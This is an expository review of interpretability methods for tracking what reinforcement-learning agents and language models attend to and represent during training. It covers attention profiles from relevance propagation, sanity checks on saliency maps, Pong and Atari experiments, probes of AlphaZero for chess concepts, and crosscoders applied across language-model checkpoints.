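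4. Multiply the sums by the neuron's relevance from the first round, add them over the neurons, and average over all inputs.

In one formula, the attention to object *o* is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where *X* is the set of inputs, *S* the neurons kept for input *x*, *R*ₖ the relevance of neuron *k* to the output, and *R*ₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ the relevance of pixel *p* to neuron *k*. One pass from the output straight to the pixels would give the same totals, apart from the neurons below the cutoff, because each step only multiplies and adds relevance. The detour has the advantage of producing a separate map for every neuron.

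Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 inputs at every checkpoint, collected from ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents. They accepted an input only if every object was visible and none overlapped. For the Atari games, they labelled moving objects by reading their coordinates from the game's memory. They also varied the cutoff from 10% to 100% and the number of inputs from 5 to 200. The number of inputs affected the values, but the overall pattern held even with few inputs.

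In an example with one input and two neurons, the neurons have relevance 0.7 and 0.3. The first neuron's map puts 0.6 on the ball and 0.1 on the paddle, and the second's puts 0.1 on the ball and 0.7 on the paddle. Attention to the ball is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

| | Ball | Paddle | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of neuron 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Map of neuron 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
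| Profile with neuron relevance 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Profile with neuron relevance 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the paddle now gets more attention than the ball because the output layer relies more on the second neuron. Neither neuron's map has changed. A new phase in the profile therefore does not prove that the hidden layers have learned to process the image differently. Checking this requires looking at each neuron's map separately.

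Attention shares also depend on one another because they add up to a fixed total. If the ball's share rises, the share of something else must fall, even if the agent uses it exactly as before.

### The earlier version and its combination metric

An earlier version of the profile, called ATOMs, appeared in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024). It used 150 inputs from an agent's own games and averaged relevance over an object's pixels with non-zero relevance, instead of summing it. This can change which object ranks higher, so numbers from the two versions are not comparable. For example, if a paddle of 40 pixels has a total relevance of 0.40 and a ball of 4 pixels has 0.20, the paddle gets twice as much attention by the sum, but the ball gets five times as much by the average.

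ATOMs also includes a second metric, for combinations of objects. For a set of objects *T*,

$$c(T) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, \delta_k(x;T)$$

where δ is 1 if neuron *k* attends to exactly the objects in *T* and 0 otherwise. An object belongs to a neuron's set if its average relevance exceeds 25% of the highest average for any object in that neuron's map. (As written, the definition also requires a relevance of exactly zero for every object outside *T*, which is stricter than the threshold alone.)

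Two agents can have the same score on one metric and different scores on the other. Suppose the first agent has two equally relevant neurons, one that responds only to the ball and one that responds only to the paddle. The second agent also has two neurons, but each responds equally to both objects. If the ball and paddle are the same size, the agents' profiles are identical, but the combination of ball and paddle scores 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The second agent's neurons could be comparing the positions of the two objects. The 25% threshold is a choice, though, and a threshold close to 100% would leave almost every neuron with a single object.

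### Edges and object size

Saliency maps have drawn heavy criticism. Beylier and colleagues respond with a framework: they turn the maps into numbers, compare agents under controlled conditions, test the agents' behaviour, follow them through training, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

A saliency map may only trace outlines. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no information about the network, and some looked strikingly similar. Large objects may also receive more relevance just because they have more pixels.

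Because the inputs are fixed, any change in the profile between checkpoints must come from the network's weights. An edge detector would give the same result at every checkpoint. With fresh inputs from each agent's current games, changes in the profile could also come from the inputs. In Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, both kinds of input gave similar overall trends, though the amounts differed at some points for DQN and its variant QR-DQN.

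The measure is less reliable for levels of attention. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their own version of Pong and left the paddles unchanged, the ball received much more attention even in the untrained network. A figure such as "60% of attention is on the bricks" therefore depends partly on how big the bricks are.

Comparing agents on identical-looking games removes much of this problem. In another test, Beylier and colleagues sped up the ball without changing any object's appearance, and the trained agents paid more attention to their own paddle. Object size can't explain that difference, but each setting had only three agents.

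### Maps that barely depend on the weights

Adebayo and colleagues also replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, working from the output back toward the input, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains a network's decisions should change when the layers that make those decisions are randomized. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, gave practically the same map throughout.

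Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in LRP with the z+ rule, the rule used for the attention profile. The shares of relevance passed from one layer to the next form a matrix without negative entries, and propagation multiplies these matrices together. Each multiplication mixes the columns of the product, which makes them more alike. After enough layers, the map has nearly the same pattern whatever relevance it started from, and the upper layers affect only its strength. To test this, Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of random relevance vectors down through the layers and measured the cosine similarity of each resulting pair, where 1 means the same direction. In a six-layer network, the median was above 0.999999.

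In the worked example, complete convergence would give both neurons the same map, perhaps 0.4 on the ball and 0.3 on the paddle. The profile would then be 0.4 and 0.3 for any mixture of the two neurons, so the output layer could stop using the ball-driven neuron without changing the profile.

The Atari agents may be less affected by this. Their second round of propagation starts at a single neuron and crosses only one fully connected layer before it reaches the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that convergence in convolutional layers is slower and partly local, so the fine pattern within a region can become fixed while the amount of relevance per region still varies. Sums over objects depend mainly on those amounts. Randomising a trained agent's output layer and computing the profile again would test this directly. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining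 Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied randomisation tests to perturbation maps on 1,000 states of each game.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise gets an excellent score on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after randomisation. When they blurred image regions and compared the effect on the output with the maps, several versions of LRP did much better than gradient methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) traces both the good and the bad results to the removal of negative values, which aligns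 the map with the input. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that results also depend on the task, since even guided backpropagation passed on purpose-built images with several objects.

These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone, but they don't remove the convergence that Sixt and colleagues derived from the z+ rule. Using fixed inputs doesn't rule out this problem either. A profile that changes during training must then depend on some weights, but these could all be in the lower layers.

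A better answer is to repeat the analysis with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation, which don't have the convergence problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods with unmodified gradients respond to randomised weights. In Beylier and colleagues' Atari comparisons, all four methods showed broadly the same trends over training, but the amounts of attention differed. For instance, SmoothGrad attributed more attention to the bricks for A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did.

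Even this check is incomplete, because the alternative profiles measure a pixel's effect on the last hidden layer without weighting each neuron by its relevance to the output. They would miss the shift from ball to paddle in the worked example. Agreement between the methods is therefore good evidence of what the hidden layer responds to, but weaker evidence of what the policy uses.

### Interpretations that nobody tests

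In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims (7%) came with further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims by changing the state of the game instead of the pixels. One well-known claim is that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps do highlight the tunnel. If the agent had a general notion of a tunnel, the highlighted area should move with it. But saliency on the tunnel faded when they shifted the bricks one way and grew when they shifted them the other way, so it depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

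In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Different manipulations of the score reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, yet the saliency of the score over time hardly changed. The saliency maps correctly suggested that the agent depended on the score display, but they did not show how. Atrey and colleagues concluded that such maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

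Beylier and colleagues respond by pairing profiles with behavioural tests. In Breakout, they recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in average reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

which is 0 if the agent plays as well as before and −1 if it scores nothing. As a control, they altered the score display and a wall, to which the agents paid little attention. In their version of Pong with two balls, they set up 100 situations in which an agent could reach only one of the balls and counted its choices. Attention predicted the outcome in both tests.

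This reply holds for the objects tested. An agent that fails when the bricks change colour does rely on how the bricks look, even if the saliency method is flawed. But most entries in a profile have not been tested this way, and neither has the order in which agents come to attend to different objects. Testing the order would require hiding or altering each object at many checkpoints to see whether the agent starts to depend on it when its value in the profile rises.

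### What object labels leave out

A profile can only contain the objects that a researcher listed in advance. Everything else counts as background, which may receive a large share of a map's total. In the custom Pong games, gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps all put more than 60% of their total on the background. LRP put most of its relevance on the objects, which Beylier and colleagues give as a reason to prefer it. However, the edge detector shows that a map can be sharp without being faithful.

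The profile also leaves out relations between objects, as Beylier and colleagues acknowledge. A good Pong player has to know how far the paddle is from the ball's path and how fast the ball is moving. The profile adds up the ball's relevance over all four screens in the stack, so an agent that uses only the ball's position could have the same profile as one that uses its speed. The combination metric comes a little closer to measuring relations, but a neuron can respond to both the ball and the paddle without computing the distance between them.

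The choice of labels also affects the result. In a simulated driving task with a remote-controlled car, Beylier and colleagues labelled the same 100 inputs at four levels of detail, from four large objects down to every geometric part, and then added random labelling errors. The profile of the one agent they examined was most sensitive to a missing object when the labels were coarse, but more sensitive to mislabelled parts when the labels were finest.

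## The order in which agents come to attend to objects

The first studies of how an agent's input attention develops compared saliency maps from a few checkpoints, mostly by eye. They showed that attention changes a lot during training but revealed little about the order of the changes.

### Attention at a few checkpoints

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders for 40 million frames each and compared saliency maps from copies of the network saved 10 million frames apart. In Breakout, saliency was scattered at first, but later the actor's map centred on the ball and the paddle, and the critic's map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent had learned to tunnel through the bricks. Half-trained Space Invaders agents attended to the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire without aiming, while fully trained ones attended to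 single targets. In Pong, attention appeared to shift only slightly, towards the ball. These are visual impressions of a few frames, and several changes between two copies would have looked like one.

Attention also varied within a game. While lining up a winning shot, the trained Pong agent attended almost entirely to its own paddle, and after the shot it attended only to the ball. These agents had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affected only the current one, so an agent could still have been using the ball's path even when the saliency map didn't highlight the ball.

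In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN-type network on Breakout six times and tracked the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel during training. For each object, they divided the average relevance of its pixels by the average relevance of all pixels in the frame, so a value of 5 would mean that a ball pixel counts five times as much as a typical pixel. The network first focused on controlling the ball, and the paddle became salient as the network learned to aim. Finally, the network attended to the corners of the field, where it dug its tunnels. This order partly follows from the game, because an agent that can't yet return the ball has little use for a tunnel. They add in an appendix that such methods can track an agent's development while it still plays too badly to succeed.

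Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, trained a network on expert players' eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look on a given screen. They then correlated its predictions with the saliency maps of PPO agents on six Atari games, using five seeds per game, 100 fixed screens and, judging by their statistics, ten checkpoints. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. Early in training, the agents' maps had more in common with a simple model that responds to colour, orientation and brightness.

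Similarity to human gaze also rose with the score, with an average correlation of 0.81 in the five games where the agents scored. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. The sixth game, Montezuma's Revenge, is more informative because the agents' attention became more like that of people even though they never scored a point. Attention can therefore change without the score changing. Guo and colleagues did not label objects, and they averaged the maps of all five seeds, so their results don't show the order in which agents came to attend to objects.

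### Three versions of Pong

Beylier and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier tracking as sparse, with fewer than a dozen measurements over a training run. They instead took measurements at regular intervals, using ATOMs, the early version of the attention profile that averages relevance within each object. They also wrote their own three versions of Pong, which look alike but reward different things.

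| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Single-ball | +1 for a point, −1 for a miss | None |
| Distractor | +1 for a point, −1 for a miss | No reward; bounces off both paddles |
| Dual-ball | +1 for a point, −1 for a miss | +1 for each return, −1 for a miss; passes through the opponent's paddle |

Both balls start in the middle and fly towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first. The opponent always keeps its paddle level with the first ball.

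In their later paper, Beylier and colleagues used the summed profile to track ten A2C agents per version. In all three versions, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle and last to the agent's own paddle, at about the time the score improved. Early in training, the profile showed little difference between objects that look alike, such as the two balls, but the differences grew later.

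The scores may come first in this order only because the agents attend to them before any training. Untrained networks already respond more to some objects than to others, depending on size and contrast, as the experiment with the enlarged ball showed.

The opponent's paddle may come next simply because it is larger than the ball and so an easier guide to the ball's height.

### Comparing trained agents

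Beylier and colleagues compared 50 trained agents from each version to see how the rewards had affected attention by the end of training. Agents from the single-ball and distractor versions attended most to the first ball, while agents from the dual-ball version attended more to the second. The distractor-trained agents still attended somewhat to the second ball, although it had never produced a reward.

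The researchers tested the difference between the two versions with two balls by an analysis of similarities (ANOSIM). This method computes the distance between every pair of agents' profiles, ranks the distances from smallest to largest and compares the average rank of pairs from different groups with that of pairs from the same group:

$$R = \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}} - \bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4}$$

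where *n* is the number of agents. *R* is about 0 if group membership makes no difference and 1 if every pair from different groups is further apart than every pair from the same group. Here it was 0.97, an almost complete separation.

The *p*-value comes from shuffling the group labels at random and computing *R* again. If *k* of 99 shuffles give an *R* at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{99+1}$$

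so the smallest possible value is 0.01, when no shuffle matches the real result. Beylier and colleagues report exactly *p* = 0.01 in the text. Their captions have *p* < 0.01, which 99 shuffles cannot produce. The true probability may be far smaller, and 9,999 shuffles would have shown this, but as it stands *R* is the more informative number.

The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the second ball also moved differently in the two versions. It passes through the opponent's paddle in the dual-ball version and bounces off it in the distractor version. The test also covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show the order in which attention developed.

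### Which ball agents go for

In the choice test, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the paddle is long. Twenty trained agents per version each played 100 such trials, and they mostly hit the ball they attended to more. Distractor-trained agents still went for the unrewarded ball in some trials, even though this meant missing the rewarded one. In ordinary play, returning the second ball has no penalty while the first is elsewhere, so agents have little reason to learn to ignore it.

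Attention and choice agree mainly across groups of agents. The reward could have changed both what the agents attend to and which ball they hit, without either affecting the other. A stricter test would check whether, among agents from a single version, those that attend most to the second ball also choose it most often.

As a control, Beylier and colleagues trained 20 more agents per version with the colours of the balls swapped and found the same preferences. But the agents see only shades of grey. The usual conversion gives the white ball a brightness of 236 and the yellow one about 226, on a scale up to 255, so brightness was unlikely to explain the preference even before this control.

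In the 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues also tested whether the displayed scores affected agents' behaviour. Agents from the dual-ball version attended to the scores more than the others did, so the researchers gave 50 of them the choice test with every combination of displayed scores, 861 in all. The scores affected different agents' choices in different ways. One group mostly hit the first ball until their own displayed score came close to 40, shortly before the game ends at 41, and then switched to the second. Another group chose according to whether the opponent's score was above or below 10.

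This is good evidence that some agents use the display, because nothing else on the screen changed. It is less clear how much they use it, because the researchers standardised each agent's choices before sorting the agents into groups, which can make a small effect look large. Attention to the scores comes first during training, but this result suggests that for some agents it evidently isn't just a leftover from the untrained network.

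### Four algorithms on four Atari games

Beylier and colleagues then followed A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms at first paid less attention to the bricks and the displayed score and more to the ball and their own paddle. Most of the change in attention also came early in the other games, and the trends were broadly similar, although A2C agents in Pong initially attended more to the opponent's score than the other agents did.

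The early shift in attention in Breakout came before noticeable gains in the score, but this doesn't establish that attention changed before behaviour. A rise from 2 points to 8 quadruples the score but is barely visible on an axis that runs to 400. A logarithmic axis, or a count of how often the agent returns the ball, might show that play improved at the same time as attention shifted.

Later in training, the algorithms diverged. The table gives approximate values for Breakout. The last column shows the relative change in reward after the researchers recoloured the bricks. A value of −1 means the agent scores nothing.

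| Algorithm | Attention to bricks | Final score | Change after recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 20% | 400 | about 0 |
| PPO | 20% | 400 | about 0 |
| DQN | 60% | 200 | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | 60% | 400 | close to −1 |

QR-DQN is the best comparison with A2C and PPO because it reached about the same score. Nobody could have predicted from the score alone that it would fail when the bricks changed colour. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents.

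This is the best match between attention and behaviour in the Atari experiments. The researchers repeated the test every million training steps on all ten agents for each algorithm, and the damage to DQN and QR-DQN approached total failure during training. The finding about the bricks also held with all three alternative saliency methods.

DQN and QR-DQN both learn from a replay buffer, which can present the same rare arrangement of bricks to the network many times. To test whether this explains their attention to the bricks, Beylier and colleagues trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million entries. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60% with the larger buffers. Among DQN agents with similar scores, those with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, the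 researchers changed a suspected cause and saw attention and behaviour change together, which they could not have shown by only tracking agents during training. Beylier and colleagues report that Lapuschkin and colleagues had also linked the development of strategy in Breakout to the size of the replay memory.

At the end of training, profiles differed by algorithm in every game. With ten agents for each of the four algorithms, *R* was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The *p*-value was again 0.01 for each game, the lowest that 99 shuffles allow. The four algorithms also differed in learning rate, batch size and the amount of random exploration. Apart from buffer size, the comparison does not show which of their differences matters.

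### Simulated arms

The third set of experiments used PPO agents that control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents receive camera images and proprioceptive data, which are numbers such as joint angles and velocities that describe the arm's position and movement.

In one task, the arm has to reach a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car within ten seconds. Attention to proprioception rose first, while the agent earned most of its reward by moving its hand towards the joystick. Attention then shifted to vision as parking the car began to earn more reward. In the other task, the arm has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. Attention to vision rose there too, as the reward for correct presses increased, but proprioception still received more attention overall. In both tasks, attention within proprioception moved from accelerations to velocities.

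It is unclear how many agents these curves represent. Beylier and colleagues describe three agents per task in the main text, each with its own seed, and an appendix figure also averages over three, but the caption of the main figure gives ten. Three seems the safer assumption, especially since training a single agent took several days.

The buttons in the second task never move, so an agent can learn where they are and press them by feel. To test whether this explained the low attention to vision, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm and compared them with ten agents trained on fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons paid more attention to the buttons, by about 1.3 standard deviations (*p* = 0.009). They call the test a paired t-test, but the published numbers fit a test of two independent groups, which is the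 right test here. With ten agents per group, *t* is 1.31 × √(10/2) = 2.93, which corresponds to a *p* of 0.009 with 18 degrees of freedom. When they repeated the analysis with gradients, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive.

They interpret the reliance on proprioception as possible overfitting to a redundant cue. But the agents with moving buttons were much worse at their task, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so their extra attention to the buttons could mean that they were still searching for a working strategy. A more direct test of overfitting would be to move the buttons for agents trained on fixed ones and count how often they press the old positions.

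### Does anything force the order?

In the car-parking task, the order in which the agent comes to attend to objects probably follows from the task and its reward. The arm has to reach the joystick before the car can move, and the agent receives reward for reaching before it receives much for parking. An agent that followed the reward at every moment would therefore need proprioception first and vision later. If training began with the hand already on the joystick and the agent still attended to proprioception first, that would suggest the order comes from the network or the learning process.

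The order in Pong is harder to attribute to the reward, since it appeared in three versions with different rewards. However, all three reward the first ball in the same way and share the same screen layout, opponent and algorithm. Other settings related to reward can change what an agent attends to. When Guo and colleagues trained Breakout agents with a discount of 0.9, so that only the near future mattered much, attention was mostly on the ball. With a discount of 0.9999, it moved to the display at the top of the screen.

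The agent's own behaviour may also explain why it attends to its paddle last. In a simplified Pong, the ball and paddle heights are random and evenly spread over the screen, and the right action is to move up whenever the ball is above the paddle. An agent that knows only the ball's height can move up when the ball is in the upper half and be right 75% of the time. An agent that knows only its paddle's height can do equally well by moving up when the paddle is in the lower half, so the two heights are equally useful. But an untrained agent moves at random, and its paddle may stay near the middle for long periods. While it does, the ball's height alone gives the right action almost every time. The paddle's height becomes useful only once the agent starts to move across the whole screen, so attention to the paddle would be a result of better play. Starting every rally with the paddle at a random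 height would test this.

The evidence on timing is consistent with attention influencing score or score influencing attention. In the 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues selected the periods of notable score improvement by hand, on plots that also showed the attention curves, instead of applying one fixed rule to both, so the apparent match in timing is weak evidence. They also describe the common pattern as one of successfully trained agents. If agents that failed to learn also came to attend to their own paddles, the link with the score would be much weaker.

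The later paper improves on this by using the same inputs at every checkpoint, whereas the earlier version took inputs from each agent's own games. Attention to the agent's own paddle came late in both papers, so differences in inputs between checkpoints are unlikely to explain why it came late. For the custom Pong games, though, the repeats with other saliency methods covered only trained agents, so they don't test the order. Those methods also attributed much more attention to the agent's displayed score than relevance propagation did, so the place of the scores in the order may depend on the method.

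None of these experiments blocked a shift in attention to see whether the score would still rise. One could do this by hiding the agent's paddle from the network for the first two million steps, or by penalising relevance on it during training. The closest test so far is Beylier and colleagues' experiment with an enlarged ball. Attention to the paddles fell during training, whereas it rose slightly in the standard game, yet the agents learned in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. With a faster ball, attention to the agent's own paddle rose above attention to the opponent's, and learning took about 4 million steps. Each setting had only three agents, but the results suggest that agents can learn to play well without a late rise in attention to the paddle, and that the rise is larger when the game requires more precise positioning.

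### Curiosity-driven agents

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) studied agents that also receive rewards for exploring. One uses an intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards the agent for reaching situations that its own model predicted badly. Pandev trained this agent and four others, including DQN and PPO, for a million steps on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and compared saliency maps from five checkpoints.

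The ICM agent's attention gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectable items, while the DQN agent's attention developed little. This fits the general finding that attention moves towards useful parts of the screen, but it does not show which objects the agent came to attend to first, because Pandev judged the maps by eye and did not add up saliency per object. The paper also introduces a measure of how fast attention changes and reports higher rates for agents that learn only from fresh play, but does not give the values.

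The comparison with DQN is hard to interpret for other reasons. DQN's reward stayed low throughout, so its lack of development may mean only that it never learned the game. Pandev also describes DQN's saliency as narrow in the introduction but broad in the results, and does not state how many seeds each agent had.

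## Concepts and dimensions in hidden layers during training

Input attention shows which parts of the input affect a network's output, but not what the hidden layers compute from them. Researchers mostly study hidden representations in two ways. They test whether they can read a specific concept from a layer, such as a threat in a chess position, which usually requires a guess about what the network might be learning. They also count how many independent directions the representations use, which requires no such guess but doesn't show what the representations encode.

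### What a probe can show

A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of the hidden units,

$$\hat c = w \cdot z + b$$

where *z* is the representation of an input and ĉ is the predicted value of the property *c*. The researcher fits *w* and *b* on one set of inputs and measures the error on another. For a numerical property the usual score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat c)^2}{\sum (c - \bar c)^2}$$

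which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. Fitting a new probe for every layer at every checkpoint shows where and when the property becomes readable. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the property by itself from a layer that had done none of the work.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the property, and the probe may be detecting a correlated property instead. In the version of Pong where the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball, a probe for the ball's height would succeed on an agent that represents only the paddle. A low *r*² is inconclusive too, since the network may encode the property in a way that a weighted sum can't recover.

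### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns chess entirely by playing against itself, so nobody gives it human concepts. Its network has 20 blocks of layers, each producing 16,384 numbers. The network outputs a probability for every move and a prediction of the game's result, and a tree search uses both to look ahead during play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the blocks at many checkpoints of a million-step training run.

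The researchers took most of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. These include material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, space and the engine's total score. The researchers added 116 narrower concepts, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. The positions came from human games rather than AlphaZero's own, so the inputs stayed the same as the program improved. As controls, the researchers also fitted probes that used the raw board as input and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

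Many concepts started to become more readable at about 32,000 steps. Stockfish's total score was barely readable early on and improved substantially after 16,000 steps. At 64,000 steps it had an *r*² above 0.75 from the tenth block onward, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Concepts such as check and the capture of a queen became more readable through the first several blocks, partly because each filter covers only three by three squares, so information about a bishop's long diagonal needs several layers to cross the board. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move became more readable throughout the network, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead even without the search. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became readable.

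The rise is stronger evidence for a phase than the levelling off. AlphaZero's learning rate fell to a tenth of its earlier value after 100,000 steps, which could have flattened the curves. The learning rate was constant around step 32,000, so it can't explain the rapid change there. But the probe results are reported at steps that mostly double from one to the next, so the start of that change can be dated only roughly.

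McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's evaluation of each position from six Stockfish concepts. Material had a noticeable weight from 16,000 training steps, king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000, and space only late in training. In a separate fit that used only piece counts, the implied piece values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. Predicting the evaluation comes closer than probing to measuring whether the network uses a concept, but it still shows only a correlation between concepts and outputs.

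AlphaZero's choice of moves changed in the same period. For about 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the standard king's pawn move, 1. e4, within 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The combined probability of four common replies to that move rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's co-authors, also compared checkpoints of the program by looking at 100 games from each of three matches between them. He gave his assessment before he saw the measurements. The table lists his findings and the openings alongside the concepts.

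| Steps | Inside the network | In play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | Material becomes a strong predictor of the network's evaluation | The version at 32,000 steps judges exchanges of pieces better than the one at 16,000 |
| 30,000–64,000 | Many concepts become readable; king safety, threats and mobility gain weight | Standard openings take over; judgement of king safety improves |
| 64,000–128,000 | Stockfish's score becomes only slightly more readable; piece values settle | The program judges better which attacks will succeed |

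These kinds of evidence agree well considering how different they are, and the concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. Openings began to change at about 25,000 steps and many concepts at about 32,000, but the second figure is too rough to show which changed first. Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play, but the support for this is weak. In matches from prepared openings, the later version's advantage was only slightly larger in tactical positions than in quiet ones (365 against 343 rating points from 32,000 to 64,000 steps, and 152 against 123 from 64,000 to 128,000).

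### From readable to usable

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested the difference between representing a concept and using it. It paired probes of an AlphaZero agent with behavioural tests of whether the agent could use a concept to win at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Performance on the behavioural tests improved about halfway through training, and the agent passed them with search before its network chose the right moves unaided. For the bridge, a pair of stones that the opponent can't separate, relevant information seems to have built up before the agent could act on it, about 60% of the way through training. Even at the end of training, in a quarter of the tests on moves to avoid, the agent still played one that could not affect the game.

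These probes can only find concepts that people already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracted unnamed concepts from AlphaZero, using its training history to select complex positions. The researchers checked that another AI agent could learn each concept, then gave four leading grandmasters examples to study.

### Crosscoders and a shared dictionary

Researchers can also look for features in a language model without listing them first. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them. But if one trains a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

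$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{c}$$

Here *x*<sub>c</sub> is the representation of the same token at checkpoint *c*, *f* lists the strengths of the features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has one strength shared by all checkpoints but a separate output direction for each. Training reduces the reconstruction error and penalises active features, so a feature gets a short output direction at any checkpoint where it is useless.

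Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to three language models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. They trained each crosscoder, which had 16,384 features, on the middle layer's output for 400 million tokens. They chose checkpoints by plotting accuracy on subject–verb agreement (for example, "The keys are" against "The keys is") and the similarity of the middle layer's activity between checkpoints, then looking for shifts in either.

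| Model | Chosen checkpoints, by tokens seen |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The Pythia checkpoints are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, at two million tokens per step. Accuracy rose from near chance at step 64 to above 90% at step 2,000.

A feature's importance depends on how much the model's answers would suffer without it. Let

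$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

The indirect effect of a feature is the increase in *m* when its strength is set to zero. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.2, so *m* is −1.1. If setting the feature to zero changes both probabilities to 0.4, *m* rises to 0 and the effect is 1.1. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) divides the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum across all checkpoints. Effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.1 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55.

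The shares don't show the size or sign of an effect. A feature that harms the answer at one checkpoint and helps equally at another would get 0.5 for each. To account for size, Bayazit and colleagues focus on the features with the largest effects. They estimate these effects from gradients instead of deleting each feature in turn, and they acknowledge that this does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship.

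### Grammar features over training

In Pythia, important features at step 512 often responded to particular tokens, such as the ending "-ans" in "vans" or the word "woman". By step 2,000, some responded to a whole class, such as plural nouns for people. By the end of training, some responded to prepositions and others to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions". OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period, and new features for groups of nouns were still appearing as training approached three trillion tokens.

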